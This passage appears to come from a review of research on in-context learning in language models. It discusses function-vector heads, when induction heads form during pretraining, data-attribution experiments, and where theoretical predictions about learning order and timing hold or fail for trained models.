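Interventions give more direct evidence. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot learning in larger models depends mainly on attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Induction heads mattered less, although they may help the function-vector heads develop during training.

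The evidence is against the claim that a prompt works like fine-tuning the whole model. No one has ruled out that some layers do something like gradient descent on a small internal model, and the regression theorems can't settle this because they assume training on regression prompts.

### Which predictions carry over

The theorems have been most useful for predicting what training learns first and how the data affect it. In language models, induction heads form abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that they formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. The S-shaped growth in the two-weight example showed that such sudden changes can happen without a change in the data.

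Experiments in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) support this explanation for language models. The training examples that contributed most to the induction heads were spread evenly over training instead of clustering around the transition. Inserting influential examples from any stage into the transition window sped up the heads' development, which continued even when 95% of the examples in that window were masked.

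The data also affects trained models in broadly the way the theorems describe. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that induction heads form only if pairs of adjacent tokens repeat often enough and the first token of a pair predicts the second reliably enough. Kawata and colleagues' theorem has a similar threshold, although it concerns the variety of gaps between tokens. Ye and colleagues' theory showed which training graphs to leave out.

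Predictions about exact weights, rates and iteration counts have mostly not matched trained models. Yang and colleagues' bound on training time is hundreds of times too high even for the network it describes, and in Zhu and colleagues' trained model, quantities that were predicted to grow forever levelled off. For language models, Aoyama and colleagues use a simple equation in the batch size and the context size to predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Theorems about the population loss could not have produced this equation, since they do not include batch size.

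The predicted order of learning can also depend on the optimizer, as Dragutinović and colleagues' comparison of gradient flow with Muon showed.
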